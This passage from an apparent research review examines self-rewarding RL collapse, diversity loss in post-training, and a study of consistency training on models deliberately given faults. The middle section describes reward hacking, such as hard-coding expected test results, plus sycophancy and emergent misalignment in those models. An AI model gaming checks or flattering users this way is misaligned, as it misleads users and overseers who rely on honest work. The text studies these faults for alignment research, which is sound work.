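The same failure occurred in other experiments after very different amounts of training. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, majority-vote training of Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO collapsed after about 50 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports training Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. Accuracy rose for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as the model converged on a single output. In that study, majority-vote training helped only models specialized in mathematics.

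### Five rewards compared

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs. For each reward, they tuned the settings separately and then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 DAPO problems.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most common final answer | Gradual decline |
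| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Very short responses |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy at each token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every extra token lowers it, and the model learned to write very little. Averaging over tokens removes that penalty on length, but a model can then raise its score by adding text it finds easy to predict, such as by repeating a phrase it has just written.

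Training on the majority vote initially matched or exceeded the accuracy of training on correct answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples, and nearly every setting eventually failed. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. They conclude that collapse is a basic limit of such rewards and that tuning only postpones it.

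According to an explanation cited by He and colleagues, the first gains come from learning to format answers correctly rather than from better reasoning. Base models often fail to format answers correctly, and any reward that a program computes from a correctly formatted answer will teach them to do so.

### When sharpening helps

He and colleagues trained the same model on one problem at a time, using 25 random problems from MATH-500 and the trajectory-level entropy reward. On 22 problems, the model kept its initial answer, right or wrong, and became more certain of it. It switched from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. When the model switched from wrong to right, the sample with the highest reward had usually been correct even though the model's single most likely solution was wrong.

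Sharpening therefore helps when the model's confidence is a good guide to correctness and reinforces errors when it is not. He and colleagues use this to explain collapse, but I think it explains only part of it. If every question kept its original majority answer, accuracy would level off at the accuracy of the original vote rather than fall to almost nothing. Their convergence theorem assumes that the majority answer to each question never changes, but when a model comes to answer 1 to everything, nearly all of its majority answers have changed.

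The missing step is interference between questions, which Hwang and Hwang saw in their multiple-choice experiment. Giving the same answer to every question is a simple rule, and on hard problems it may be easier to learn than thousands of separate answers. SRT's developers offer a similar explanation.

He and colleagues varied the amount of training data, and their results fit this account. They trained on between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems, always for 600 steps. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. Repetition cannot be the cause of the collapse, because the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest. With 32 problems, the model can memorize an answer to each and stop receiving any training signal. Its KL divergence from the original model reached only 0.057, about half the value for 512 problems.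 The threshold would probably differ for other models and data, given that SRT was stable on 12,000 easier problems.

He and colleagues therefore recommend majority-vote training for small sets of test problems. In one experiment, they trained a model on 32 problems for which its original majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, and the model had become more certain of its wrong answers, with agreement still rising. Its accuracy on two other benchmarks improved anyway.

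Interference can also be useful. In another test, He and colleagues trained the model on single problems where the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, and it learned to solve two problems outside the training set. These were favorable cases, since both had switched from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly.

### What predicts collapse

The choice of starting model is a better predictor of when collapse happens than the training settings are. He et al. track the share of rewards that match those the model would have received if graded against the correct answers. If all the samples agree on a wrong answer, every reward is mistaken and this share is zero. They call the training step at which the share falls below 1% the Model Collapse Step.

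Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A version of the Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning examples kept its share above 80% throughout, although it started with lower entropy. High initial entropy therefore does not protect a model from collapse, which depends on how often the model's most common answers are right.

Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers. Under settings chosen to cause collapse quickly, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Measuring the number of steps to collapse requires no correct answers and used less than a fifth as many tokens as full training, so a developer could use this test to choose a base model. The test does not identify which questions the majority vote gets wrong, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement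 Learning* (2026) says the field still lacks a formal framework for when such votes are reliable.

He and colleagues see more promise in rewards based on checking a solution. They trained models to combine numbers into an expression that reaches a target, a task where checking is much easier than solving. Each model judged its own expressions, and that judgment, rather than agreement among its answers, served as the reward. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

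### Adding a reward for novelty

A model can become uniform well before it collapses. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the 500 problems of MATH-500 with only a majority-vote reward. The model's entropy fell sharply and its reasoning became shorter. They then trained the same model with EVOL-RL, which keeps the majority-vote reward and adds a reward for unusual reasoning.

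EVOL-RL turns the reasoning in each response into an embedding and computes a novelty score:

uᵢ = 1 − (0.5 s̄ᵢ + 0.5 mᵢ)

Here s̄ᵢ is the average similarity to other responses on the same side of the vote, and mᵢ is the highest similarity to any response in the whole batch. If these are 0.8 and 0.9, the novelty is 0.15. The method then rescales the scores within the majority and within the minority, so that the least novel response on each side gets ũᵢ = 0 and the most novel gets 1. The reward is:

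- −1 for a response without a valid numerical answer
- 0.5 + 0.5ũᵢ for a response with the majority answer, which gives between 0.5 and 1
- −1 + 0.5ũᵢ for a response with any other answer, which gives between −1 and −0.5

Under the plain vote, training on a problem stops once all the responses agree. EVOL-RL still gives those responses different rewards, and its rescaling stretches even small differences in reasoning across the full range. The training therefore encourages variation in a model that always reasons the same way.

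The table shows accuracy after training on MATH-500. Each cell gives pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer, followed by pass@16. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA is a multiple-choice science test.

| Test | Original model | Majority vote only | EVOL-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67.4 / 89.6 | 79.3 / 83.2 | 79.8 / 93.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 10.0 / 28.0 | 19.0 / 43.2 |
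| AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 7.2 / 29.9 | 16.1 / 41.9 |
| AMC | 39.3 / 75.2 | 47.6 / 72.0 | 50.3 / 82.2 |
| GPQA | 34.4 / 85.6 | 36.2 / 75.9 | 38.8 / 89.1 |

On the training problems, rewarding the majority answer raised single-answer accuracy by 12 points but lowered pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in sixteen tries, by 6. The gap between the two measures shrank from 22 points to 4. EVOL-RL reached the same single-answer accuracy while raising pass@16. The pass@16 figures for GPQA are less informative, because sixteen random guesses among its four options would include the right answer 99% of the time.

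Majority-vote training had a larger effect when it used the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Single-answer accuracy on those problems rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, but pass@16 fell from 32.4% to 16.7%, because the model now solved the same five problems every time and never solved the other 25. The reward also encourages uniform wrong answers. If those had become as uniform as the right ones, agreement between answers would suggest near-certainty on every problem, even though the model was wrong on five out of six. With EVOL-RL, single-answer accuracy on the same problems was 20.6% and pass@16 was 40.9%.

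In He and colleagues' theorem, the ideal result of majority-vote training drops every minority answer but keeps the original mix of ways to reach the majority answer. Actual training also lost much of that mix, in the same way that ordinary reinforcement learning can let one correct answer displace another that earns the same reward.

The comparison between the two methods does not isolate the effect of the novelty reward, because EVOL-RL also rewards token-level entropy and allows larger updates toward high-scoring responses. Zhou and colleagues argue that these two changes could not escape the pull of the majority without the novelty reward, but the table only compares using all three changes with using none.

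EVOL-RL also offers little protection to a minority answer. The least novel majority response earns a full point more than the most novel minority one. If a model is split 70/30 between two answers, the reward still pushes it toward the first, though it favors varied reasoning in support of that answer. The higher pass@16 shows that some variation in the answers survived training anyway.

### Giving every answer some credit

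RESTRAIN, a method from Yu and colleagues, trains on every answer in the group instead of only the majority answer. It treats each answer as possibly correct and gives more weight to those with more votes. With this and two other changes, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 51.0%, almost as high as when it was trained with correct answers, and training stayed stable. When they used only the majority answer but kept the other two changes, the average fell to 37.5%, slightly below the untrained model. Giving all the answers equal weight made training collapse even sooner.

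Weighting answers by their votes weakens the push toward the majority answer because the updates for competing answers partly cancel. With two answers, GRPO's update for "B is correct" is the exact opposite of its update for "A is correct". If the weights equal the vote shares, a 70/30 split therefore gives a net push toward A that is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times as strong as under an ordinary majority vote. A 51/49 split reduces the push to 0.02 times, whereas the ordinary vote pushes toward the narrow winner at full strength. RESTRAIN's actual weights follow an adjustable curve, but the model still moves toward its majority answer, only more slowly when the vote is close.

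The other two changes discourage uncertainty more directly. RESTRAIN gives less weight to problems on which the original model gave inconsistent answers. It also penalizes every response to a problem when no answer gets at least three of 16 votes. This penalty makes sense in mathematics, where such scattered answers are nearly all wrong.

### Teaching a model to state its confidence

Repeated sampling could instead teach a model to report its uncertainty. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The model expressed near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, although only 57.2% were right.

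Cacioli sampled ten answers from the model to each of 2,000 questions and counted how many were correct. The number correct determined the confidence the model should state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The model got 48% of the questions right every time and 36% wrong every time, and only 15% fell in between.

In the planned experiment, Cacioli kept only the questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training on false answers. This removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets. Most of the remaining targets were 95%, and the model learned to repeat that number. After training, it expressed near-maximum confidence 98.4% of the time.

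The chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 0.554 to 0.509. A value of 0.5 means that the confidence carries no information about whether an answer is right. Accuracy also fell, to 49.6%.

Cacioli then restored the missing questions and trained again. The measure rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions, better than the 0.701 for the entropy of the model's first token. When Cacioli shuffled the targets among the questions as a control, the measure was 0.501, so the model had learned more than a format. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, the improvement was smaller, from 0.535 to 0.616.

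The model now assigned 95% confidence to about half of the questions and 5% to nearly all the rest. It answered 77.1% of the first group correctly and 22.3% of the second. These confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well but are far too extreme to be calibrated. Accuracy was still 7.5 points lower than before training. Cacioli had not planned this second experiment and treats it as exploratory, so it needs replication.

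The targets also depended on an answer key. If Cacioli had counted how often the ten samples agreed, instead of how often they were right, any question that the model always answered with the same error would have had a target of 95%, and training would not have taught the model to doubt that answer.

SRT's easy-problem safeguard, like the filter, removes the questions on which the model is least sure, and it could have a similar effect. The two methods train different things, so the filter result does not directly apply to SRT. But a developer who selects training problems by how much the model's answers agree, in order to prevent collapse, should check that the model can still express doubt about the problems left out.

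### Questions with several valid answers

Nearly all of these experiments used problems with one correct final answer, so a program could count votes by checking which answers matched. He and colleagues note that many general tasks have no suitable way to count votes. Sixteen stories will all differ, so a developer would first have to decide which differences matter. EMPO, a method in their catalog, groups responses by meaning and rewards each according to the size of its group. If a model trained this way were asked to name a cat, the name it gave most often would get the highest reward, however good the others were.

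Majority-vote training probably looks better on mathematics problems than it would on questions where every answer is acceptable. When a problem has only one correct answer, dropping the minority answers removes many errors and does harm only where the majority is wrong. If every answer is acceptable, there are no errors to remove, so the model only loses good answers. None of these experiments measured how large that loss would be.

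The closest evidence is the variety of reasoning on MATH-500. A problem with one answer can have many valid solutions. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes majority voting for discarding solutions outside the majority regardless of their quality. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the model's reasoning became less varied even though the reward never favored any particular way of reaching the majority answer.

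The remedies may not transfer either. Suppose a hundred names would suit a cat equally well and a model proposes each equally often. In about 95% of groups of 16 suggestions, no name would appear three times, so RESTRAIN would penalize all 16.

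## Consistency training applied to models with known faults

Training on a majority vote can make a model more certain of its wrong answers, and consistency training might reinforce faults in the same way. Africa and Mani, two researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They gave models a fault, applied consistency training, and measured whether the fault became more or less common.

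### Inducing a fault and retraining

Most of the experiments had three phases. Africa and Mani first fine-tuned a model on flawed examples until it showed the fault. They then had the faulty model answer new prompts and used a consistency method to turn its answers into training labels. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on those labels and measured the fault again. In their worked example, Llama-3.1-8B learned to cheat on about 76% of tasks and then labeled 500 new prompts for its own retraining.

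Five of the seven methods produce labels:

- Self-confidence samples three responses and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
- Diverse decoding generates three responses with different search procedures, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- Multi-view consistency asks for a plain answer, a step-by-step answer and an answer in a structured data format. It keeps the plain answer if that matches at least one of the others.
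- Self-refinement asks the model to improve its own draft and keeps the new version.
- Self-rewarding has the model grade its response from 0 to 5, then trains on the response with the grade in front.

The other two are bias-augmented consistency training and activation consistency training, which train the model to treat a prompt with a misleading addition the same way as the prompt without it.

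The four faults were:

- Reward hacking, which means gaming the way a task is scored, for instance by hard-coding the expected test results instead of writing a working function.
- Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior, here risky financial advice, makes a model harmful on other topics too.
- Spurious correlation, in which a model relies on a shortcut. These models learned to rate restaurant reviews as positive if they mentioned ambiance.
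- Sycophancy. The models learned from about 20 problems on greatest common divisors to confirm a user's correct answer, and the test was whether they also confirmed wrong ones.

The seven models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, plus Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. Africa and Mani ran the smaller models with five random seeds and the 70B models with one. They report a total of 602 runs, but their results by fault add up to 682 because they include 160 runs of activation and bias-augmented training, while the total includes only 80.

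### Results by fault

The table gives changes in percentage points. The fourth column shows the range of averages across the five labeling methods, for models of up to 20 billion parameters.

| Fault | Average rate before | Runs in which it fell | Labeling methods | Activation training | Bias-augmented training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | 111 of 175 (63%) | −27.7 to −1.5 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
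| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 115 of 160 (72%) | −5.3 to +0.2 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | 86 of 173 (50%) | −3.9 to +2.5 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 78% | 43 of 174 (25%) | −1.7 to +7.8 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, seldom reduced sycophancy, and had no consistent effect on spurious correlation. Results varied widely between runs. Diverse decoding reduced reward hacking more than any other labeling method, by an average of 27.7 points, but the standard deviation was 28.6.

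Africa and Mani describe the other 75% of sycophancy runs as amplification, but that share also includes any runs with no change. Some models may also have had little room to become more sycophantic, since the average rate was already 78%. The p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹ for sycophancy, assume the runs are independent, although several methods started from the same faulty model.

Some of the measurements depend on GPT-4o as a judge. For emergent misalignment, it scored each response from 0 to 100, and scores below 30 counted as misaligned. Moving that cutoff between 20 and 40 did not change the direction of the result in the 75 runs that Africa and Mani rechecked. The share of responses counted as misaligned fell by an average of 1.6 points with a cutoff of 20 and 6.7 points with a cutoff of 40, so most of the improvement came from borderline responses rather than the worst ones.

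The large effects of activation and bias-augmented training may partly reflect damage to the models. Models trained with these methods averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, compared with about 52% for the labeling methods. The paper's breakdown by base model doesn't match these averages, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Damage alone could lower reward hacking, because a model that can no longer follow a task may also fail to exploit it. It could also raise sycophancy, because a model that can no longer do arithmetic cannot correct a user's mistakes in it.

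One possible cause is the training target. Irpan and colleagues, who saw little change in MMLU scores, took their clean-prompt targets from the model before training. Africa and Mani's appendix describes recomputing the target at every step, apparently from the model being trained. A target that changes with the model would allow the constant solution, in which the model responds the same way to every prompt.

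### When picking the best sample makes a fault worse

Several labeling methods generate a few responses and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani's Proposition 3.2 gives a condition for this to amplify a fault. If higher-scoring responses are at least as likely to show the fault as lower-scoring ones, keeping the top response cannot make the fault rarer, and drawing more samples cannot lower its rate. If higher-scoring responses are less likely to show the fault, the effect reverses.

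Suppose half of a model's responses score high and half score low, and that 80% of the high-scoring ones are sycophantic but only 40% of the low-scoring ones. A single random response is sycophantic 60% of the time. Among three responses, at least one scores high 87.5% of the time, so the highest-scoring response is sycophantic 75% of the time. With eight responses, the figure is almost 80%. If the two rates were swapped, picking the best of three would lower sycophancy from 60% to 45%. If they were equal, picking the best of three would not change the rate.

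The data were mostly close to this last case. Africa and Mani sorted responses into ten groups by score and found that the fault rate usually varied by less than 10 points between groups. It ranged from 47% to 56% for diverse decoding on reward hacking in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Choosing among these groups could change the share of faulty labels by at most nine points, yet reward hacking rose by an average of 23 points across the 70B runs. But the proposition applies only to the labels, and fine-tuning could turn a small difference in labels into a larger one in the model.

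They also varied the number of samples from 1 to 16, using a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reward hack. Drawing one sample, which leaves nothing to select from, worked about as well as drawing many. Self-rewarding reduced reward hacking by 22.0% with one sample and not at all with eight. Self-confidence reduced it by 17.1% with one sample, 19.5% with four and 9.8% with sixteen. These may be relative changes rather than percentage points, because a related test reports a 39% fall from the same stated baseline of 22.78%. The experiment covered only one model and one fault, so it does not show whether selection matters for sycophancy.

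Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a shift in distribution, meaning that the labels as a whole differ from what the model normally writes, whichever candidate wins. They support this with an experiment that replaced half of the labels with responses from other models. Responses from an ordinary 8B Llama model roughly doubled the reduction in reward hacking, while those from the stronger 70B-Instruct model nearly eliminated the reduction. Neither distribution shift nor label quality readily explains why the stronger model's responses helped less.

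### Training on a single greedy answer

In greedy self-training, the faulty model writes one answer to each prompt at temperature 0 and is then trained on that answer without any scoring or filtering. Africa and Mani tested this on four models with five seeds each. Reward hacking fell in 70% of the runs, by an average of 7.1 points, and emergent misalignment fell in 80%, by an average of 0.8. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points on average, whereas four of the five labeling methods raised it by 4 to 8 points. They infer that training on a model's own answers is enough to suppress some faults, while scoring and selection amplify sycophancy.

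The evidence for the second half of this inference is mixed. Sycophancy fell in only 6 of the 20 greedy runs (30%), close to the 25% for the main experiments. Most of the labeling methods also sampled at a higher temperature, so selection was not the only difference between them and greedy self-training. Multi-view consistency is a closer comparison because it also generates answers at temperature 0 and differs mainly in discarding answers that are inconsistent across formats. On matched models and seeds, it left sycophancy 7.2 points higher than greedy self-training did. The p-value was 0.042, uncorrected for multiple comparisons, so the result needs replication. If it holds, filtering for agreement was itself harmful, as it was when Cacioli's filter removed the questions that could have taught a model to express doubt.

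The greedy result is also hard to explain as simple sharpening. Under that explanation, training on labels generated at temperature 0 should make a model that usually agrees with mistaken users agree almost always, but average sycophancy hardly changed.

In another control, a separate reward model picked the best of several responses, as in many commercial training pipelines. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average rise was just 1.5 points. So the pattern doesn't depend on the faulty model judging itself.

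### Stable habits and brittle ones

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces behavior that is stable across samples and prompts, and removes brittle behavior. To test this, they compared the labels that the 8B and 70B instruction-tuned models produced for the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two sets of labels was about ten times higher for reward hacking than for sycophancy. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the hacks varied. Some repeated the same question to raise a count, and others guessed the test cases.

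This comparison doesn't separate stability from the narrowness of the task. The sycophancy data contained one kind of arithmetic problem, while the reward-hacking test covered six categories of task, so answers to the test would vary more even if the models were equally stable. The comparison also uses two different models rather than one model under different conditions.

At 70B, reward hacking rose in all 10 runs. Africa and Mani propose that larger models cheat more coherently, which would make the habit stable. The effects on the other faults did not reverse. Emergent misalignment fell in all 10 runs, by an average of 22.2 points, spurious correlation fell in 9, and sycophancy fell in 4 but rose by 8.2 points on average. The 10 runs for each fault came from applying five labeling methods to only two faulty models, with one seed each. Africa and Mani call the findings exploratory.

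If this interpretation is right, it supports part of the worry about dogmatism. A consistency method doesn't use information about which answers are true, so it would strengthen a stable error as readily as a stable correct belief. But the experiments measured how often a fault appeared, not how confident the model was or whether evidence could change its answer. Sycophancy is also a form of drift. The habit of agreeing with mistaken users is stable, but the model's answers change with each user, so it isn't dogmatic about them.

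### Why ordinary models became less sycophantic

Activation and bias-augmented consistency training reduced sycophancy in ordinary models. The usual explanation is that these methods copy a model's behavior on clean prompts to prompts with a hint, so the result depends on whether the clean behavior is sound. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe, and filtered their data to keep only prompts on which the original model behaved safely.

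A later experiment by Gautam, Africa and colleagues supports this explanation. They used inoculation prompting, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples under a system prompt that calls for the harmful behavior. The model then behaves well without that prompt, but the fault returns when the prompt does. Bias-augmented training taught three such models to answer with the prompt as they would without it. Misaligned answers fell to nearly zero with the prompt and stayed there without it. These faults were artificial too, so artificial origin alone cannot explain why sycophancy grew in Africa and Mani's models.

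Africa and Mani reconcile their result with earlier work in the same way, noting that their sycophantic models' clean answers often already contained the fault. This explanation is plausible for the labeling methods but less so for activation and bias-augmented training. Their example of a clean sycophancy prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which gives the model no user opinion to agree with. A loss of arithmetic ability may better explain the results for those two methods.

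The type of starting model also mattered. Africa and Mani tried to induce sycophancy in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over the five labeling methods, sycophancy then rose by 19.8 points in the base version and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. The average amplification is therefore weak evidence about finished assistants, and is more relevant to developers who apply consistency training to a base model before RLHF.

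### What happens to correct hints

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reports the missing test of correct hints, run on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It compares activation, attention and bias-augmented training with rate matching, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model choose the hinted option about as often with the hint as without it.

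One experiment used questions that a model got wrong on its own and added a hint toward either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. Afterward they followed both far less, and correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Across methods and models, the drop for correct hints ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong hints.

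The benefit was also mostly limited to prompts laid out like the training examples, which always put the hint before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the hint to the end of the prompt, activation and attention training removed less than a tenth of the effect of wrong hints. They also reset a few attention heads that carry hints to the answer. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining hint-induced errors, much as it had before training, so the training had weakened the effect of hints without removing the mechanism behind it.

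Fine-tuning each model on its own clean answers, a control without any hints, reduced hint-following in Gemma but increased it in Llama. Gemma's reduction on the main test was two thirds as large as the reduction from bias-augmented training. This agrees with Africa and Mani's finding that training on self-generated answers can change behavior even without a consistency requirement.

The hints were bare statements such as "I believe the answer is B", and they were wrong on 80% of the training questions. The result shows that the models did not learn to use their own partial knowledge to tell correct hints from wrong ones. But ignoring the hints was reasonable under those conditions, so the result does not show that the models would ignore a good argument or a reliable document.

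## Where variety and calibration are lost in post-training

The hint experiments added one kind of training to models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, and often reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Comparing copies of a model saved before and after each of these stages shows which stages narrowed its answers. Most of this evidence comes from small open models because companies often keep the base versions of their commercial models private.

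### The dispute over text-davinci-002

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by a researcher writing as janus, described a lack of variety in the replies of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model. When asked "Are bugs real?", the model gave nearly the same reply every time, even at temperature 1, which was that there is no one answer to the question. It often assigned its next token a probability above 99%. The older base model, davinci, gave varied replies. When asked for a random number from 0 to 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97.

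Raising the temperature did not help. At 1.4 the replies barely changed, and at 1.9 they turned into nonsense. A calculation shows why. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives 0.9% between them, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens the remaining 0.1%. At a temperature of 2, the nonsensical tokens together get about 84% and the sensible alternatives under 4%.

Janus at first blamed RLHF, then learned that OpenAI had not used it on text-davinci-002. The company had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, a form of supervised training.

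Researchers at Conjecture, where janus had done this work, then tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. Their 2023 post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports that the model lacked the preference for 97 and that the base model's entropy was not consistently higher across four prompts. They also retested a story about a chatbot's lawyer that text-davinci-002 kept ending by having the lawyer leave. The original davinci ended it the same way in 6 of 10 attempts, although at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive. They suggested that the KL penalty in RLHF limits how far entropy can fall, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

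One commenter objected that text-davinci-003 was far more stubborn than its predecessor when writing poetry, and that next-token entropy might not reveal this. If a model ends every story with a wedding but varies the events before it, its token probabilities may look normal. The Conjecture post measured only a few prompts, so it did not rule out RLHF as a cause of lost variety, but it did show that supervised fine-tuning might also be one.

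### Comparing RLHF with supervised fine-tuning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of the post-training stages in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They compared models built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA after supervised fine-tuning with the same models after RLHF. They did this separately for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and following instructions.

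They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts at temperature 1 and measured diversity in three ways: the number of distinct word sequences, the distance between the answers' embeddings, and how often answers contradicted each other. They measured diversity within a prompt by scoring each set of 16 answers and averaging the scores. They measured it across prompts by scoring a collection of one answer to each prompt, which shows whether a model writes similar text whatever the question.

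Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF substantially reduced diversity within a prompt and, on some measures, across prompts. But it also improved the models' outputs, as judged by GPT-4, especially on unfamiliar inputs such as news articles for the summarizer. In the summarization experiment, they set the KL penalty's strength, β, to 0.05. In theory, if a model is equally likely to give either of two answers and one is preferred 60/40, training at that setting makes it give the preferred answer more than 99.9% of the time, so the penalty did little to protect diversity.

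These findings compare RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how much variety the supervised stage had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) measured diversity at each step of a controlled pipeline, separately for the model's token predictions and its finished outputs. It found that supervised and reward-based training affected the two differently, which supports the commenter's point that token entropy alone can mislead.

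### Three versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the same question through Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a checkpoint from every stage. They compared 13 models with 7 billion parameters, all descended from one base model:

- Think reasons step by step before answering. Its supervised data were about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by just two other models. Preference training and reinforcement learning followed.
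- Instruct answers directly. It went through the same sequence of methods, but its supervised data came from more sources and left out the reasoning.
- RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. It has six variants, trained on different kinds of tasks.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and contested questions of value. They removed Think's reasoning before comparing its answers. They measured semantic diversity by the distance between the answers' embeddings, and the table shows how much each stage changed it, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

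| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came during supervised fine-tuning. Instruct lost much more than Think during preference training, although both used direct preference optimization. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because two related teachers write similar answers, and a model that imitates them becomes uniform early and has little variety left to lose by then.

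The comparison does not fully separate the effects of data and method, because Instruct's supervised training started from Think's supervised checkpoint rather than from the base model. Diversity at that checkpoint was already down to 38% of the base level, and training on Instruct's broader data then raised it to 62%. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning can restore variety as well as remove it, but the shared training also makes it less surprising that the two versions ended up with similar diversity.

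The models lost variety in meaning more than in wording. Averaged over the tasks, the effective number of different answers among 16 samples fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. On a story-writing task, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A language model judge still preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

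Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's answers were uniform because it wrote out its reasoning first. When they forced the model to answer directly, accuracy fell by 18% on grade-school mathematics and 32% on a programming test, but semantic diversity hardly changed. The uniformity must therefore be in the model's weights, not in the format of its replies. Answering without reasoning is an unusual condition for a model trained to reason, so this test is weak evidence of how diverse Think would have been if its developers had trained it without reasoning examples.

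RL-Zero kept most of the base model's variety, but also many of its errors. Its variants answered 50% to 61% of the grade-school problems correctly, compared with 93% for Think. RL-Zero's greater variety more likely comes from skipping the two earlier stages, or from changing less overall, than from the lack of a KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that removing the penalty may help preserve diversity, but Think and Instruct had none in their reinforcement learning either.

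### What the fine-tuning data contribute

Supervised fine-tuning loss is lowest when a model's answers are as varied as its training data, so if a model learns a narrow set of responses well, its answers will have little variety too.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* by controlling the variety of the data. They trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model on sets of about 200,000 short stories, with 5, 14 or 48 equally common topics. The model wrote about fewer topics when the data covered fewer. Because the training method and the number of stories stayed the same, this is stronger evidence for the role of data than the comparison between Think and Instruct.

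Springer and colleagues also compared released base models with their instruction-tuned versions, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and a judge model labeled features such as the main character's name, the location and the genre. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models fit the narrow fine-tuning data more closely.

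The released models had also been through preference training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues therefore trained three smaller models with supervised fine-tuning only. The entropy of the story features fell from 8.24 to 6.86 in the smallest model, from 8.47 to 6.64 in the next, and from 8.56 to 6.88 in the largest. Supervised fine-tuning alone was enough to reduce the stories' variety, but the middle model lost the most, so the results only partly support the idea that collapse worsens with size. Adding more fine-tuning examples made the stories less varied.

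Their remedy separates what a response is about from how it is written. During pre-training, the model learns to write short tags, such as a topic or location, before each passage. Fine-tuning teaches it to respond to a prompt and its tags, but mostly leaves the tags out of the loss, so the narrow data have less effect on which topics it chooses. The largest model recovered about 85% of the lost story diversity, with average benchmark accuracy almost unchanged. The method works much worse on a model that did not see tags in pre-training, so developers can't simply apply it to an existing base model.

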